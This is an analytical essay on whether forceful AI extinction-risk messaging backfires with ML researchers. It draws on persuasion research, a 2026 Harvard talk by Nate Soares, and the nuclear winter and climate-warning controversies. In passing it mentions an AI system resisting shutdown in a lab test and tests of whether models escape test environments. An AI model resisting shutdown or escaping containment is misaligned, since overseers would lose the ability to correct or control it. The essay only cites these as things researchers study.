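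The effect of wording on reactance is modest. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) pooled 33 studies and found a correlation of 0.20 between wording that threatened people's freedom and reactance. The correlation was 0.21 for anger alone, and anger had a correlation of −0.23 with persuasion. If wording affected persuasion only by making people angry, the correlation between threatening wording and persuasion would be about −0.05 (0.21 × −0.23), and wording would explain about 0.2% of the differences in how far people were persuaded. This estimate is rough because it leaves out negative thoughts and assumes that anger made people harder to persuade.

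Another review, *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025), combined 35 studies of health messages with 10,658 participants and found that results varied a lot from study to study. *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (Petrova, 2026) reports that reactance was consistently but weakly linked to less persuasion. The more threatening messages used words such as "must" and "have to", while the milder ones used "could" and "consider". Adding more threatening features to a message did not predict a stronger reaction. These results support Hobbhahn's decision to explain the worry about AI instead of pressing people to share it, but suggest that wording alone makes only a small difference.

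A bad argument can annoy people, just as a bossy one does. *The Intertwined Model of Reactance for Resistance and Persuasive Boomerang* found that poor arguments and personal insults both produced anger and negative thoughts. An irritated researcher may therefore be objecting to the advocate's tone, the reasoning, or both. To tell these apart, experimenters can also ask people whether they felt pushed, for example by having them rate "The message tried to make a decision for me".

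### The backfire effect

Someone who resents a message may still find it slightly persuasive. A backfire effect occurs when the message moves the person's belief in the opposite direction from the one intended.

Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported the best-known example in 2010. They gave students a mock news article about President George W. Bush's defence of the Iraq war. Some versions included a correction, which said that an official report had found no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Among conservatives, 64% of those who read the correction agreed that Iraq had such weapons just before the invasion, compared with 32% of those who didn't. But the experiment included only 33 conservatives, so a few students account for the difference.

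Their other results were mixed. In a modified version of the Iraq experiment a few months later, the correction made conservatives less likely to believe Iraq had the weapons. A correction about tax cuts did backfire among conservatives. One about stem cell research failed to persuade liberals but did not backfire.

Later experiments made the backfire effect look rare. Wood and Porter (2016), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested 52 issues on more than 10,100 people in five experiments. They chose divisive issues, where a backfire seemed most likely, but found no correction that caused one. *Processing political misinformation* reports two more experiments in which people believed false claims less after reading an explanation than before, whatever their politics.

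Correcting a political fact is quite different from arguing about a future catastrophe, which nobody can look up. Guess and Coppock (2018) came closer to that kind of argument in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, which tested arguments and evidence about three policies. Soon after a mass shooting in Orlando, they ran an experiment with 2,122 Americans. About two-thirds saw invented research for or against gun control, and the rest saw none. Another 1,169 people watched videos about the minimum wage, and 686 read invented studies of whether the death penalty deters crime. (These last two counts come from *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*, which corrects several figures without changing the conclusions.) Guess and Coppock had asked participants for their opinions beforehand, so they could analyze separately the people who disagreed with what they were about to see.

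Of the 24 estimated effects on supporters and opponents of each policy, 23 were in the direction of the message. The exception was a tiny shift among supporters of gun control, well within the margin of error. People who had opposed a higher minimum wage became 0.77 points more favourable on a seven-point scale after watching two videos in support of it. In the death penalty experiment, people who read two studies showing deterrence differed by about one point on a seven-point scale from people who read two showing the opposite, among supporters and opponents alike. In the minimum wage and death penalty experiments, the effects were weaker but still present at least ten days later.

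An average can hide people who moved against the message. If a message moves 90 people one point toward its position and ten people one point away, the average still rises by 0.8. Guess and Coppock acknowledge this limit, and also suggest that a backlash may be more likely in disputes where the two sides routinely insult each other. Some arguments about AI on Twitter are of this kind.

Research on messages about the scientific consensus on climate change shows that people can feel reactance without a backfire effect. Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022), in *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives*, describe earlier experiments in which such messages made some American conservatives or Republicans angry and argumentative. They then combined 20 experiments with 19,200 participants to test whether the messages had the opposite of their intended effect on opinions.

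Overall, the messages moved attitudes towards the consensus by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The estimate was 0.11 for liberals and 0.06 for conservatives, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For conservatives, the 95% confidence interval ran from just below zero to 0.13, so the true average effect might be zero, but a sizeable average backfire is very unlikely. Rode and colleagues also calculated that the effect in a new experiment on conservatives could plausibly fall between −0.06 and 0.19, so a small backfire in one setting would be compatible with their results.

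### Identity-protective cognition

Identity-protective cognition means judging evidence so as to stay in good standing with one's group. Guess and Coppock summarise Yale law professor Dan Kahan as arguing that rejecting a scientific consensus can be "expressively rational" if it reinforces one's membership of a group. One ML researcher's private opinion about extinction will hardly affect whether it happens, but a researcher who voices an unpopular opinion could lose colleagues' respect.

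In Kahan's best-known experiment, he and his colleagues gave about 1,100 Americans a table of results to interpret. They told some participants that the numbers showed whether a skin cream cured a rash, and told others that the same numbers showed whether a ban on carrying concealed handguns reduced crime. People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream problem. On the gun problem, they did better mainly when the right answer suited their politics, so liberals and conservatives with the best numerical skills disagreed the most.

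If skill makes motivated reasoning worse, ML researchers' expertise could make them better at explaining away a warning. But in a 2023 replication with a large sample of Americans, Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no link between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning. The claim that skill worsens the bias is therefore much less secure than it once seemed.

Tappin and colleagues have also objected that experiments like Kahan's can't distinguish loyalty to a group from ordinary reasoning based on different prior beliefs. A conservative who already thinks that gun bans don't reduce crime has some reason to check carefully a table that seems to show they do, just as a physicist would with a report of faster-than-light travel. Group membership and prior belief usually go together, so the same data fit both explanations.

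The same problem arises with ML researchers. Suppose two of them read that an AI system resisted shutdown in a laboratory test. One has seen many badly designed tests and suspects this is one of them, while the other has seen systems behave strangely and believes the report. The first may be protecting the field's reputation, or may just have different experience. To find out, an experimenter would have to record what both thought of such tests beforehand, then change something that affects their standing but not the evidence, such as whether their colleagues will see their answers.

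### How a weak argument can reasonably lower belief

Even if an argument really does make someone believe its conclusion less, that doesn't prove they are biased. Guess and Coppock point out that backlash is compatible with Bayesian reasoning, the standard mathematical account of how to revise a belief in light of evidence. For example, a researcher can reasonably become less convinced after hearing a weak argument from someone they expected to give the best one available.

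Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that AI poses a serious risk of extinction. A prominent advocate comes to speak, and the researcher expects to hear the strongest case anyone has. The researcher thinks that if the risk is serious, there is an 80% chance the advocate will have a strong argument and a 20% chance of a weak one. A clever speaker can also make a good case for something false, so the researcher thinks that if the risk is not serious, there is still a 30% chance of a strong argument and a 70% chance of a weak one.

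The argument turns out to be weak. Bayes' rule gives the new probability that the risk is serious:

(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.70) = 0.02 / 0.65 ≈ 3%

The researcher has become less worried, without any anger or group loyalty, because the lack of a good argument was evidence against the risk. A strong argument would have raised the estimate to about 23%.

How far the estimate falls depends on who is speaking. Suppose the researcher hears the same weak argument from a stranger online, and would expect strangers to argue weakly 90% of the time if the risk were serious and 95% of the time if it were not. The estimate then falls only from 10% to about 9.5%. On this account, a weak argument from a famous advocate lowers the estimate much more than one from an unknown enthusiast.

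The researcher can reason soundly from a mistaken assumption about how good the advocate's case would be. The advocate may be a poor speaker, or may have simplified the argument for a general audience. If so, the remedy would be to direct the researcher to the stronger case.

### Inoculation

In the Bayesian example, a weak argument lowers the researcher's belief straight away. Inoculation makes people more resistant to a later argument, even if their belief has not yet changed.

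William McGuire, an American psychologist, developed inoculation theory in the early 1960s by analogy with vaccines. He worked with beliefs that people had rarely heard anyone question, such as the value of brushing one's teeth often. People who had read a weak attack on such a belief, together with a rebuttal, were better able to resist a stronger attack later. A 2010 meta-analysis by John Banas and Stephen Rains, covering 54 tests, found that inoculation produced more resistance than no message or a message that only supported the belief.

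Steven Byrnes's story about the researcher and the doomer resembles inoculation, but it differs from the usual experiment because the doomer supplies only a weak argument, whereas McGuire also supplied the rebuttal. An ML researcher can probably think of a rebuttal without help, particularly if the argument contains a technical mistake. Inoculation also protects a belief that someone already holds, so it fits a confirmed sceptic better than a researcher who has no opinion.

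An experiment could distinguish inoculation from Bayesian reasoning by varying the order of the arguments. Suppose the researcher in the example later hears a strong argument from a second advocate and treats the two talks as independent evidence. Under Bayesian reasoning, the estimate rises from 3% to about 8%, and it would also end at about 8% if the strong argument came first. Inoculation predicts that researchers who hear the weak argument first will end up less worried than those who hear the strong one first. If so, the first advocate to visit a laboratory would have a particular responsibility to argue well.

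### Losing people's regard without changing their beliefs

A message can lower people's opinion of its source even if it doesn't change their beliefs. Criticising the source is one way people restore a threatened freedom, and Reynolds-Tylus cites research linking reactance to unfavourable opinions of the source.

*Investigating the Effects of Threatening Language, Message Framing, and Reactance* provides an example from an organ donation campaign. In a sample of 1,350 people, threatening wording lowered the message's average credibility rating by about 0.13 points, or roughly a seventh of a standard deviation, a difference unlikely to arise by chance. Anger hardly changed, so readers may trust a message less without being visibly annoyed by it. Participants rated the credibility of the message, not of the people behind it.

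Moral pressure seems riskier. *Guilt Appeals in Persuasive Communication* (2021) found a correlation of 0.24 between the intensity of guilt appeals and anger across eight studies. Making people feel guiltier did not predict a larger effect on their attitudes or intentions. Telling researchers that their work endangers everyone may therefore make them angrier without making them more likely to change course.

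Climate messages show a similar difference between belief and regard. Rode and colleagues point out that one group of researchers who denied that consensus messages cause reactance also found that conservatives considered the messages more manipulative than liberals did. A message can evidently shift people slightly towards its conclusion while making some of them suspicious of the motives behind it.

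Dislike of the advocates is the more likely route to a backlash among ML researchers. A researcher might leave a talk with a slightly higher estimate of extinction risk but a lower opinion of the advocates, and might then refuse to review their papers, warn students away from them, or sign the next letter against a bill they support. LeCun's quarrel with Yudkowsky in April 2023 followed this pattern. Their dislike grew, and neither man showed any sign of changing his mind about AI.

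There is less evidence on how unwelcome persuasion affects people's regard for the persuader than on how it affects their beliefs. Experimenters usually question people within minutes of showing them a message, so they have shown that a message can cause a bad first impression, but not that the impression lasts for years.

### The Harvard event of March 2026

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* is one of the few tests that used the argument for extinction risk itself, delivered by a leading advocate, Nate Soares. Harvard University's *Harvard Science Book Talk* (2026) advertised the event with his book's subtitle, "Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All", so attendees are unlikely to have expected a neutral lecture. According to The Tech's *Nate Soares makes the case against artificial superintelligence* (2026), Soares began by asking the audience to imagine mad scientists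 breeding highly intelligent "razor crabs" to run robots, factories and weapons.

Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered surveys both before and after the event. The surveys asked for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies develop it largely unimpeded. People chose from seven ranges, such as 20–40%, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* calculates averages from the midpoint of each range.

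The average estimate rose by 6 points, from about 51% to 57%. Of the 89 people, 29 gave a higher answer afterwards, 6 gave a lower one and 54 gave the same one. The results depended strongly on how much people had already heard or read about the arguments.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Rose | Fell | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
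| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |
| Everyone, including one person who had heard nothing | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 |

The fall among experts comes from two people. If each was equally likely to move up or down, there was a one in four chance that both would move down, which is the reported p-value of 0.25. Researchers would not normally treat such a result as evidence, so it does not support the conclusion that the talk persuaded the public but backfired with experts.

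These ten people also described themselves as experts in the arguments about AI risk, an answer that a philosopher or campaigner could have chosen without being an ML researcher. Only 8 of the 89 participants were faculty members or academic researchers of any kind.

The two who moved down may have been persuaded by something they heard at the event. Kestin had asked, for example, whether language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. If that convinced them, their move down would not be a case of persuasion backfiring.

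The increase among everyone else also calls for caution. Soares, who gave the talk, and Kestin, who led the conversation, also wrote the paper. The surveys were anonymous, which should have reduced pressure to please the hosts, but 40 people answered only the first survey, so the results exclude any who left in irritation. The audience was also far more worried than ML researchers are, with a median estimate of around 50% before the talk, compared with 5% in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. The event shows that a blunt talk can increase worry in a willing audience, but not how the same talk would affect sceptics.

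### From the public to ML researchers

Backfire effects are rare, and this probably holds to some extent for ML researchers too. Guess and Coppock found no backlash among people with extreme opinions or those who considered an issue especially important, and researchers can be persuaded by evidence. A sensible argument about AI is unlikely to regularly convince them of the opposite.

The reactance effects were small, but that finding is less likely to apply to ML researchers. Most of those experiments used health advice, such as telling people to floss, and the freedom not to floss matters little to most people. Brehm's theory predicts a stronger reaction when the threatened freedom is important, and choosing what to work on is among the freedoms academics value most. ML researchers also know enough to produce many counterarguments, including good ones.

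A message that works on average across a population can also fail with the people it is meant for. *Do Counter-Narratives Reduce Support for ISIS? Yes, but Not for Their Target Audience* reports this pattern for messages against the extremist group. Advocates who test their message on the public could miss a similar failure among ML researchers.

Experts can also understand an opposing argument thoroughly and remain unconvinced. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which sceptics of AI risk and people concerned about it each spent 25 to 100 hours on the question. The participants included AI experts and forecasters with excellent records. Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well but still disagreed. This looks like ordinary disagreement, and it suggests that better explanations would persuade only some sceptics.

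An experiment on ML researchers could settle much of this. Field's reading experiment was a start, but it was small and did not ask what people thought of the advocates. A better one would invite authors from the leading ML conferences to take part in a paid study of the future of AI, without mentioning risk. It would first record their estimates of extinction risk, their opinions on regulation, and how warmly they felt towards AI safety researchers. A few weeks later, it would randomly assign them to read one of four texts:

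- an article on an unrelated topic in machine learning
- a technical account of why advanced AI might be hard to control
- the same account, opening with the claim that AI could kill everyone
- the version that opens with extinction, plus a passage telling researchers that they share the blame and must stop

*The cost of attributing moral blame* used a similar design with 316 meat eaters, who read a text about factory farming that blamed them, absolved them or did neither.

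The blaming text would have backfired if its readers gave lower estimates of extinction risk than readers of the unrelated article. It would not have backfired if the two groups gave similar estimates and its readers only felt less warmly towards AI safety researchers.

Three months later, everyone would read a strong argument by a different author. If those who had read the blaming text were less willing to read this argument, or found it less convincing, Byrnes would be right that one bad encounter spoils the next. To test inoculation separately, the experimenters would need more groups who read a weak argument and a strong one in different orders.

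The experiment would need about 1,900 people per group, or some 7,700 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the 0.09 standard deviations that Rode and colleagues found. Recording opinions beforehand would reduce the sample needed, because it removes much of the variation between people. If researchers' earlier and later answers had a correlation of 0.7, about 990 per group would be enough, or roughly 4,000 in all. That is slightly fewer than the 4,260 researchers whose answers the University College London team analysed.

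Even this experiment would leave out the influence of colleagues, who may mock a warning or admit that it worries them too. To include that influence, the experimenters could assign everyone in a laboratory to read the same text, then question them again after they have had time to discuss it. This would require many more participants, since members of a laboratory tend to think alike.

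## What expert reactions to climate and nuclear warnings show

The influence of colleagues is hard to reproduce in an experiment, but two older disputes offer some record of it. Popular magazines published frightening accounts of nuclear war in 1983 and climate change in 2017, and scientists who knew the subjects argued about them in public. Many disliked how the articles presented the danger. There is little sign that this made them less worried about either threat, and only weak evidence that it hurt efforts to address them.

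### Nuclear winter, from magazine to journal

In 1982, the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated that smoke from the fires of a nuclear war could block much of the sunlight. Five other scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, then worked out how cold the ground would get. Smoke high in the atmosphere absorbs sunlight but lets heat from the ground escape into space, so the surface cools. Richard Turco, one of the five, called the result nuclear winter.

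The public heard about nuclear winter before most scientists could check the calculations. According to Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), the organisers of a conference on the subject hired a public relations firm in April 1983. Sagan's *Nuclear Winter* (1983) appeared in Parade, a Sunday newspaper supplement, on 30 October, and the two-day conference opened in Washington the next day. Sagan wrote that more than 100 scientists had already scrutinised the results. The journal Science had accepted the technical paper but, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*, did not publish it until 23 December, nearly eight weeks after the Parade article.

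Sagan's main example was a war with 5,000 megatons of explosions, a fifth of them on cities and industry. Daylight in the Northern Hemisphere would fall to a few per cent of normal, and most land would cool to −25°C and stay below freezing for months, even after a summer war. The technical paper, *Nuclear winter* (Turco, Toon and colleagues, 1983), gave a range of −15°C to −25°C for many wars of several thousand megatons. Both publications warned that 100 megatons could be enough if the bombs fell on cities. Sagan also saw a real possibility of human extinction.

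He conceded that nobody could test any of this, and that the true effects might be milder. But he thought the usual scientific caution was out of place with billions of lives at stake. Scientists had underestimated nuclear weapons before. For example, a 1954 test at Bikini Atoll was about twice as powerful as expected and dropped fallout on islanders more than 200 kilometres away.

### Criticism of the science

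In *Nuclear winter*, Martin (1988) analysed the dispute and found assumptions that favoured the worst case. The original model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air and averaged sunlight over the year. It could not properly represent how the oceans, which would cool much less, would warm the land. Turco and colleagues mentioned this in their text, but their abstract and tables emphasised the extreme temperatures on land.

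The 100-megaton war was also easy to misunderstand. It involved 1,000 bombs on a great many cities, each of the right size to burn. Martin thought any realistic military use of 100 megatons would burn relatively few cities and probably cause little cooling.

The claim about extinction was weaker still. It came from a companion paper by the ecologist Paul Ehrlich and others, which raised the possibility only in its summary and conclusion and never explained how everyone would die. Martin's counterexample was Tasmania, a southern island with plenty of hydroelectric power and sheep. Julian Togelius and Gary Marcus later raised a similar objection to warnings about AI, asking how a machine would kill every human.

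Thompson and Schneider, who had both been important in the early research, published the most influential correction in 1986. *Nuclear winter reappraised* concluded from more detailed modelling that the cooling would be milder, closer to a "nuclear autumn". They did not accept that this refuted the basic warning. They revised an estimate because they had better models, as one would hope experts would, so their correction was not a backlash.

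### Criticism of the campaign

Russell Seitz, an associate of Harvard's Center for International Affairs, attacked the publicity as well as the science. In a 1986 article, which The Wall Street Journal also ran in shorter form, he argued that supporters of the peace movement had presented conjecture as fact. He quoted several eminent scientists who seemed to despise the work.

Martin wrote to the scientists to ask whether the quotations were accurate. Seitz had quoted the physicist Freeman Dyson calling the paper "an absolutely atrocious piece of science", but Dyson did not believe he had said it. Richard Feynman could not remember. Jonathan Katz confirmed that he had called nuclear winter "humbug". Victor Weisskopf thought he might have said that the science was unreliable "but the psychology is good", so he may have doubted the calculations but still approved of the campaign.

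Contempt grew on both sides, as it did in LeCun's quarrel with Yudkowsky. Sagan's side was careless about Seitz too. Turco dismissed him as a stock investment consultant who dabbled in atmospheric physics, although Seitz had a faculty appointment at Harvard at the time.

The publicity probably did not create most of the opposition. Martin found that the leading figures had taken much the same positions in earlier environmental disputes. John Maddox, the editor of Nature, had long criticised predictions of environmental doom, and the physicist S. Fred Singer had disputed claims that supersonic aircraft would seriously damage the ozone layer. Ehrlich had been warning about environmental threats for years. Someone who looked only at events from 1983 onwards could easily conclude that Sagan had turned Maddox and Singer into critics.

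The campaign did give its opponents material they could use for decades. More than 30 years later, *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016) still retold how a foundation official had organised support for the campaign.

### The oil fires and later models

Sagan damaged his credibility more obviously with a forecast that people could check. In January 1991 he warned that if Iraq set fire to Kuwait's oil wells, the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt farming across much of South Asia. Iraqi forces burned more than 600 wells. The smoke darkened the sky over the Gulf and cooled the region, but little of it reached the upper atmosphere, and farming in South Asia was not disrupted. Singer, who debated Sagan on television, had expected rain to wash the smoke out within days and was much closer to the truth. Sagan later admitted that he had not stressed the uncertainty enough.

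The oil fires tested only whether smoke rises high enough to stay up for months, which is one step in the argument for nuclear winter. A burning city might send smoke higher than a burning oil well, because many fires can merge into a firestorm with a powerful updraught. Still, the forecast had assumed that the smoke from the oil fires would rise that high, and it did not.

Later models have not settled the matter. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) reviews studies published up to 2020. Research nearly stopped after the Cold War but resumed in 2007 with models of a smaller war between India and Pakistan. Most of the newer studies found that even a war of that size would affect the climate worldwide, but one from Los Alamos National Laboratory found that the effect would be negligible.

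Such large disagreements are possible because small ones multiply. To estimate the soot in the upper atmosphere, a modeller has to estimate how much material burns, how much of it becomes soot and how much of the soot rises high enough. If, for example, each figure could be double or half the modeller's best guess, the amount of soot could be eight times the best guess or one eighth of it (2 × 2 × 2). Scouras and colleagues conclude that nuclear winter may be the worst consequence of a nuclear war, but that the science is still very uncertain. Sagan was wrong in 1983 to present the main conclusion as agreed, but it has not been debunked.

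### Whether the campaign hurt its cause

Sagan argued in *Foreign Affairs* for cutting nuclear arsenals to a small percentage of their size. Congress held hearings and ordered the Department of Defense to assess the research on nuclear winter. In 1985 the department accepted that a nuclear war might severely affect the climate, but concluded that the United States should keep its deterrent as strong as before. Sagan told Congress that he would have given a student a D for the department's report, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sagan Clashes With Defense Official on ‘Nuclear Winter’ Study*. Richard Perle, a senior defence official, called Sagan's remarks "shallow" and "demagogic".

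Perle's department rejected the remedy more than it disputed the danger, and it had reasons unrelated to Parade. It would probably have written the same report after a little-publicized article in Science, if Congress had still asked for one.

Scouras and colleagues attribute the later loss of interest mainly to the end of the Cold War, but also to impractical policy proposals, scientific uncertainty and the "problematic mixture of science and politics". The last factor supports the view that the campaign did some harm, but they base this judgement on reading the literature, and nobody has measured the effect.

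The nuclear winter warnings also had benefits. Martin reports that Soviet scientists close to Mikhail Gorbachev seem to have used nuclear winter to argue for disarmament. NTI's *When the People’s Astronomer Risked his Reputation* credits Sagan's article with reaching 10 million Americans and changing the debate about whether anyone could win a nuclear war. NTI works to reduce nuclear dangers, so it has some reason to admire Sagan. Martin was more doubtful about the effect on the public, because most people already believed that a nuclear war would kill nearly everyone.

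### "The Uninhabitable Earth"

In July 2017, New York magazine published "The Uninhabitable Earth", a long article by the journalist David Wallace-Wells about the worst effects climate change might have. It soon became the most-read article in the magazine's history. Many of its critics had spent their careers warning about climate change, so the case is a good test of how experts respond to a warning when they share the author's concern.

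Within days, Climate Feedback (2017), a group now called Science Feedback that asks scientists to check news stories, reported that 16 scientists had rated the article's overall credibility as low and that most had labelled it alarmist, imprecise and misleading. The table gives some of their objections, along with the changes listed in Science Feedback's *Scientists explain what New York Magazine article on “The Uninhabitable Earth” gets wrong* (2017).

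| Claim in the article | Reviewers' objection | Change listed |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites showed that the Earth had warmed more than twice as fast since 1998 as scientists had thought | True of one data set, but 1998 was unusually hot. Counting from 1999, the new trend was 1.6 times the old one, not 2.6 | Said the real story was much less alarming than the headlines |
| Temperatures can shift by ten degrees or more in a decade | This has happened in Greenland, not across the whole planet | Five degrees Celsius within 13 years |
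| Some carbon in frozen Arctic ground will escape as methane, with 86 times the warming power | Most would escape as carbon dioxide, and 86 is the wrong figure for this comparison | None |
| Official climate reports do not fully account for melting ice and clouds | The models behind those reports include both | None |
| Unprecedented droughts will strike nearly everywhere that now produces food | Rainfall is hard to predict, and some regions will become wetter | None |

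The methane figure of 86 is genuine, but it can mislead because scientists compare the warming power of gases by weight, while the article was about what happens to the carbon in the ground. Carbon dioxide and methane each contain one carbon atom per molecule, but a carbon dioxide molecule is 2.75 times as heavy (44 units against 16). Charles Koven, of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, therefore divided 86 by 2.75 to compare the gases per carbon atom, and got 31.

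Several reviewers complained more generally that the article described disasters without saying how likely they were. Alexis Berg of Harvard sympathised with the attempt to publicise the worst cases, but thought readers needed to know that this was the aim. Berg also objected that Wallace-Wells, by mentioning dozens of interviews with researchers, implied that they agreed with him.

Not all the reviewers objected to his tone. David Archer of the University of Chicago found mistakes but did not object to the tone. Victor Venema of the University of Bonn thought it right to discuss unlikely outcomes, because they account for much of the total risk.

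Michael Mann, a climate scientist at Penn State, said Wallace-Wells's article exaggerated the science, when the established evidence was worrying enough. In a Washington Post article, Mann, Hassol and Toles (2017) also argued that frightening people often makes them disengage or even deny the problem. Wallace-Wells could have answered the first criticism by correcting his facts, but the second would have required a less frightening article.

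Wallace-Wells (2017) published an annotated version that week, with his sources and four corrections or adjustments that he called minor. He defended everything else, arguing that far more people were complacent about climate change than were paralysed by fear, and that journalists had neglected the frightening half of the range of possible outcomes. He accepted the label "alarmist" because he thought people should be alarmed.

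Pierre Friedlingstein of the University of Exeter feared that opponents would easily refute Wallace-Wells's article and then dismiss climate change altogether. Something like this happened within ten days, when The Federalist's *NY Magazine Says Earth Will Be Uninhabitable By End Of Century. Wrong* (2017) compared Wallace-Wells to street preachers announcing the end of the world. But the piece also mocked government agencies and people who testify to Congress, so its author evidently had a low opinion of climate warnings in general. The example shows that opponents can make use of an exaggerated article, but it isn't evidence that such articles create opponents.

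### Experiments on frightening messages

The best-known evidence for Mann's point about fear comes from Feinberg and Willer's *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011). They suggested that dire warnings threaten people's belief that the world is just and orderly, and that some people protect this belief by doubting the warning. They first asked 97 Berkeley undergraduates for their views on global warming and on whether the world is just. The students then read an article that ended with either apocalyptic consequences or possible solutions. Those who read the hopeful ending were more open to believing in global warming, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Global Warming Warnings Can Backfire*.

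A second experiment, described in Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*, had only 45 participants. Half unscrambled sentences suggesting that justice prevails, and the other half unscrambled sentences suggesting that it often doesn't. The first group reported 29% more scepticism about climate change and 21% less willingness to reduce their carbon footprints. This supports the idea that belief in a just world matters, but the experiment varied that belief and not the message, so it can't show by itself that frightening messages do harm.

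A far larger study had more complicated results. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu et al., 2024) tested 11 kinds of message or exercise on 59,440 people in 63 countries. It measured belief in climate change, support for policies, willingness to share information, and effort on a tedious task that got real trees planted.

| Outcome | What worked best | Increase |
|---|---|---|
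| Belief | Making climate change seem closer to home | 2.3% |
| Support for policies | Writing a letter to someone in a future generation | 2.6% |
| Sharing information | Gloomy facts about climate change | 12.1% |
| Effort on the tree-planting task | Nothing | None |

Gloomy facts were the best way to get people to share information, but they reduced effort on the tree-planting task and lowered support for climate policies among sceptics. An advocate who counted only shares would have concluded that they worked. Likewise, the 169 million views of Jacob Coxon's post may not show that it changed what people support or do.

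Results also differed between countries. The letter increased support for policies by 10% in the United States but reduced it by 2% in India, according to the Darden School of Business' *Study Unearths Ways to Bolster Global Climate Awareness and Climate Action* (2024). Some of the smaller national differences may be due to chance.

### Whether advocacy costs scientists their credibility

Seitz objected partly to scientists campaigning at all. In 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested whether campaigning makes the public trust a scientist less. According to The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?*, they showed more than 1,200 American adults a short biography of an invented climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of six versions of a Facebook post by him, with different degrees of advocacy.

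His credibility suffered in only one of the six posts, the one calling for new nuclear power plants. It did not suffer when he discussed policy options, urged people to act or made another specific recommendation, according to Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*. Kotcher told The Scientist for *The Science of Science Advocacy* that climate scientists had "considerable latitude" to advocate. The exception suggests that people object to particular proposals more than to scientists making proposals. This conclusion is tentative because it depends on one post about one technology, and the participants were not experts.

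Fellow scientists may be less forgiving than the public, and they may also be too cautious. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) found in *Climate change prediction* that climate scientists had underestimated at least some important effects of global warming, especially in reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). They also found some overestimates, but fewer. They argued that scientists err "on the side of least drama" because they value restraint and dispassion.

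If Brysse and colleagues are right, an expert's complaint that a warning is alarmist partly reflects the profession's tendency to understate risks. The AAAI panel and David Krueger described a similar reluctance among AI researchers. But this tendency doesn't show that any particular warning is correct. The models that soon replaced the early estimates of nuclear winter predicted milder effects, even though Sagan had expected further surprises to be bad.

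### How far the comparison with AI goes

Climate scientists were in a much stronger position to correct Wallace-Wells than ML researchers are to correct people who warn of extinction. Oreskes notes in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* that the IPCC had concluded by 1995 that there was strong evidence of human influence on the climate. Mann could therefore tell readers that Wallace-Wells's article exaggerated and that the accepted science was bad enough, without being taken for a denier. When the pause letter appeared, AI had no body comparable to the IPCC and researchers disagreed widely about the risk, so a researcher who objected to one claim about AI could easily seem to be dismissing them all.

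Nuclear weapons had already killed people in two cities, so Sagan was adding a new consequence to an accepted danger. The extinction that AI safety advocates fear has no precedent. Nuclear winter is a closer parallel, because it had never happened either and no experiment could safely reproduce it. Sagan's team could, however, check their methods against the cooling caused by volcanic eruptions. AI researchers can test whether a model resists shutdown or escapes a test environment, but they have no agreed way to calculate the likelihood of a catastrophe from the results.

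The experts' interests also differed. ML researchers are hearing that their own work may kill everyone, whereas climate scientists do not build power stations and most of the scientists who argued about nuclear winter did not build bombs. The closest counterparts to ML researchers in the 1980s were Pentagon officials and weapons scientists such as Edward Teller, who thought the claims about nuclear winter were exaggerated. ML researchers are therefore likely to resist warnings more than climatologists resisted Wallace-Wells's.

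Some practical lessons hold despite these differences. A sympathetic specialist could have caught several of the mistakes in "The Uninhabitable Earth" before publication. Wallace-Wells had talked to dozens of researchers, but an interview doesn't give a researcher the chance to correct a draft. The organisers of the pause letter made a related mistake when they cited the "Stochastic Parrots" paper without first consulting its authors.

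Advocates should also be careful with dates. Sagan's forecast about Kuwait proved wrong within months, and his critics could use it against the theory of nuclear winter, which the forecast had barely tested. If 2030 passes without a disaster, sceptics will quote Coxon's warning about the end of the decade, even though a 10% risk would leave a 90% chance of no disaster. An advocate who gives a date should give the probability in the same sentence.

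Kotcher's result is less reassuring for AI risk outreach than it first appears, because most of what Dr Wilson recommended was familiar and the public had been hearing about climate policy for decades. Many proposals about AI are newer and more drastic. If a call for nuclear power plants was enough to damage a scientist's credibility, the TIME op-ed's call for airstrikes on data centres could do much more damage.
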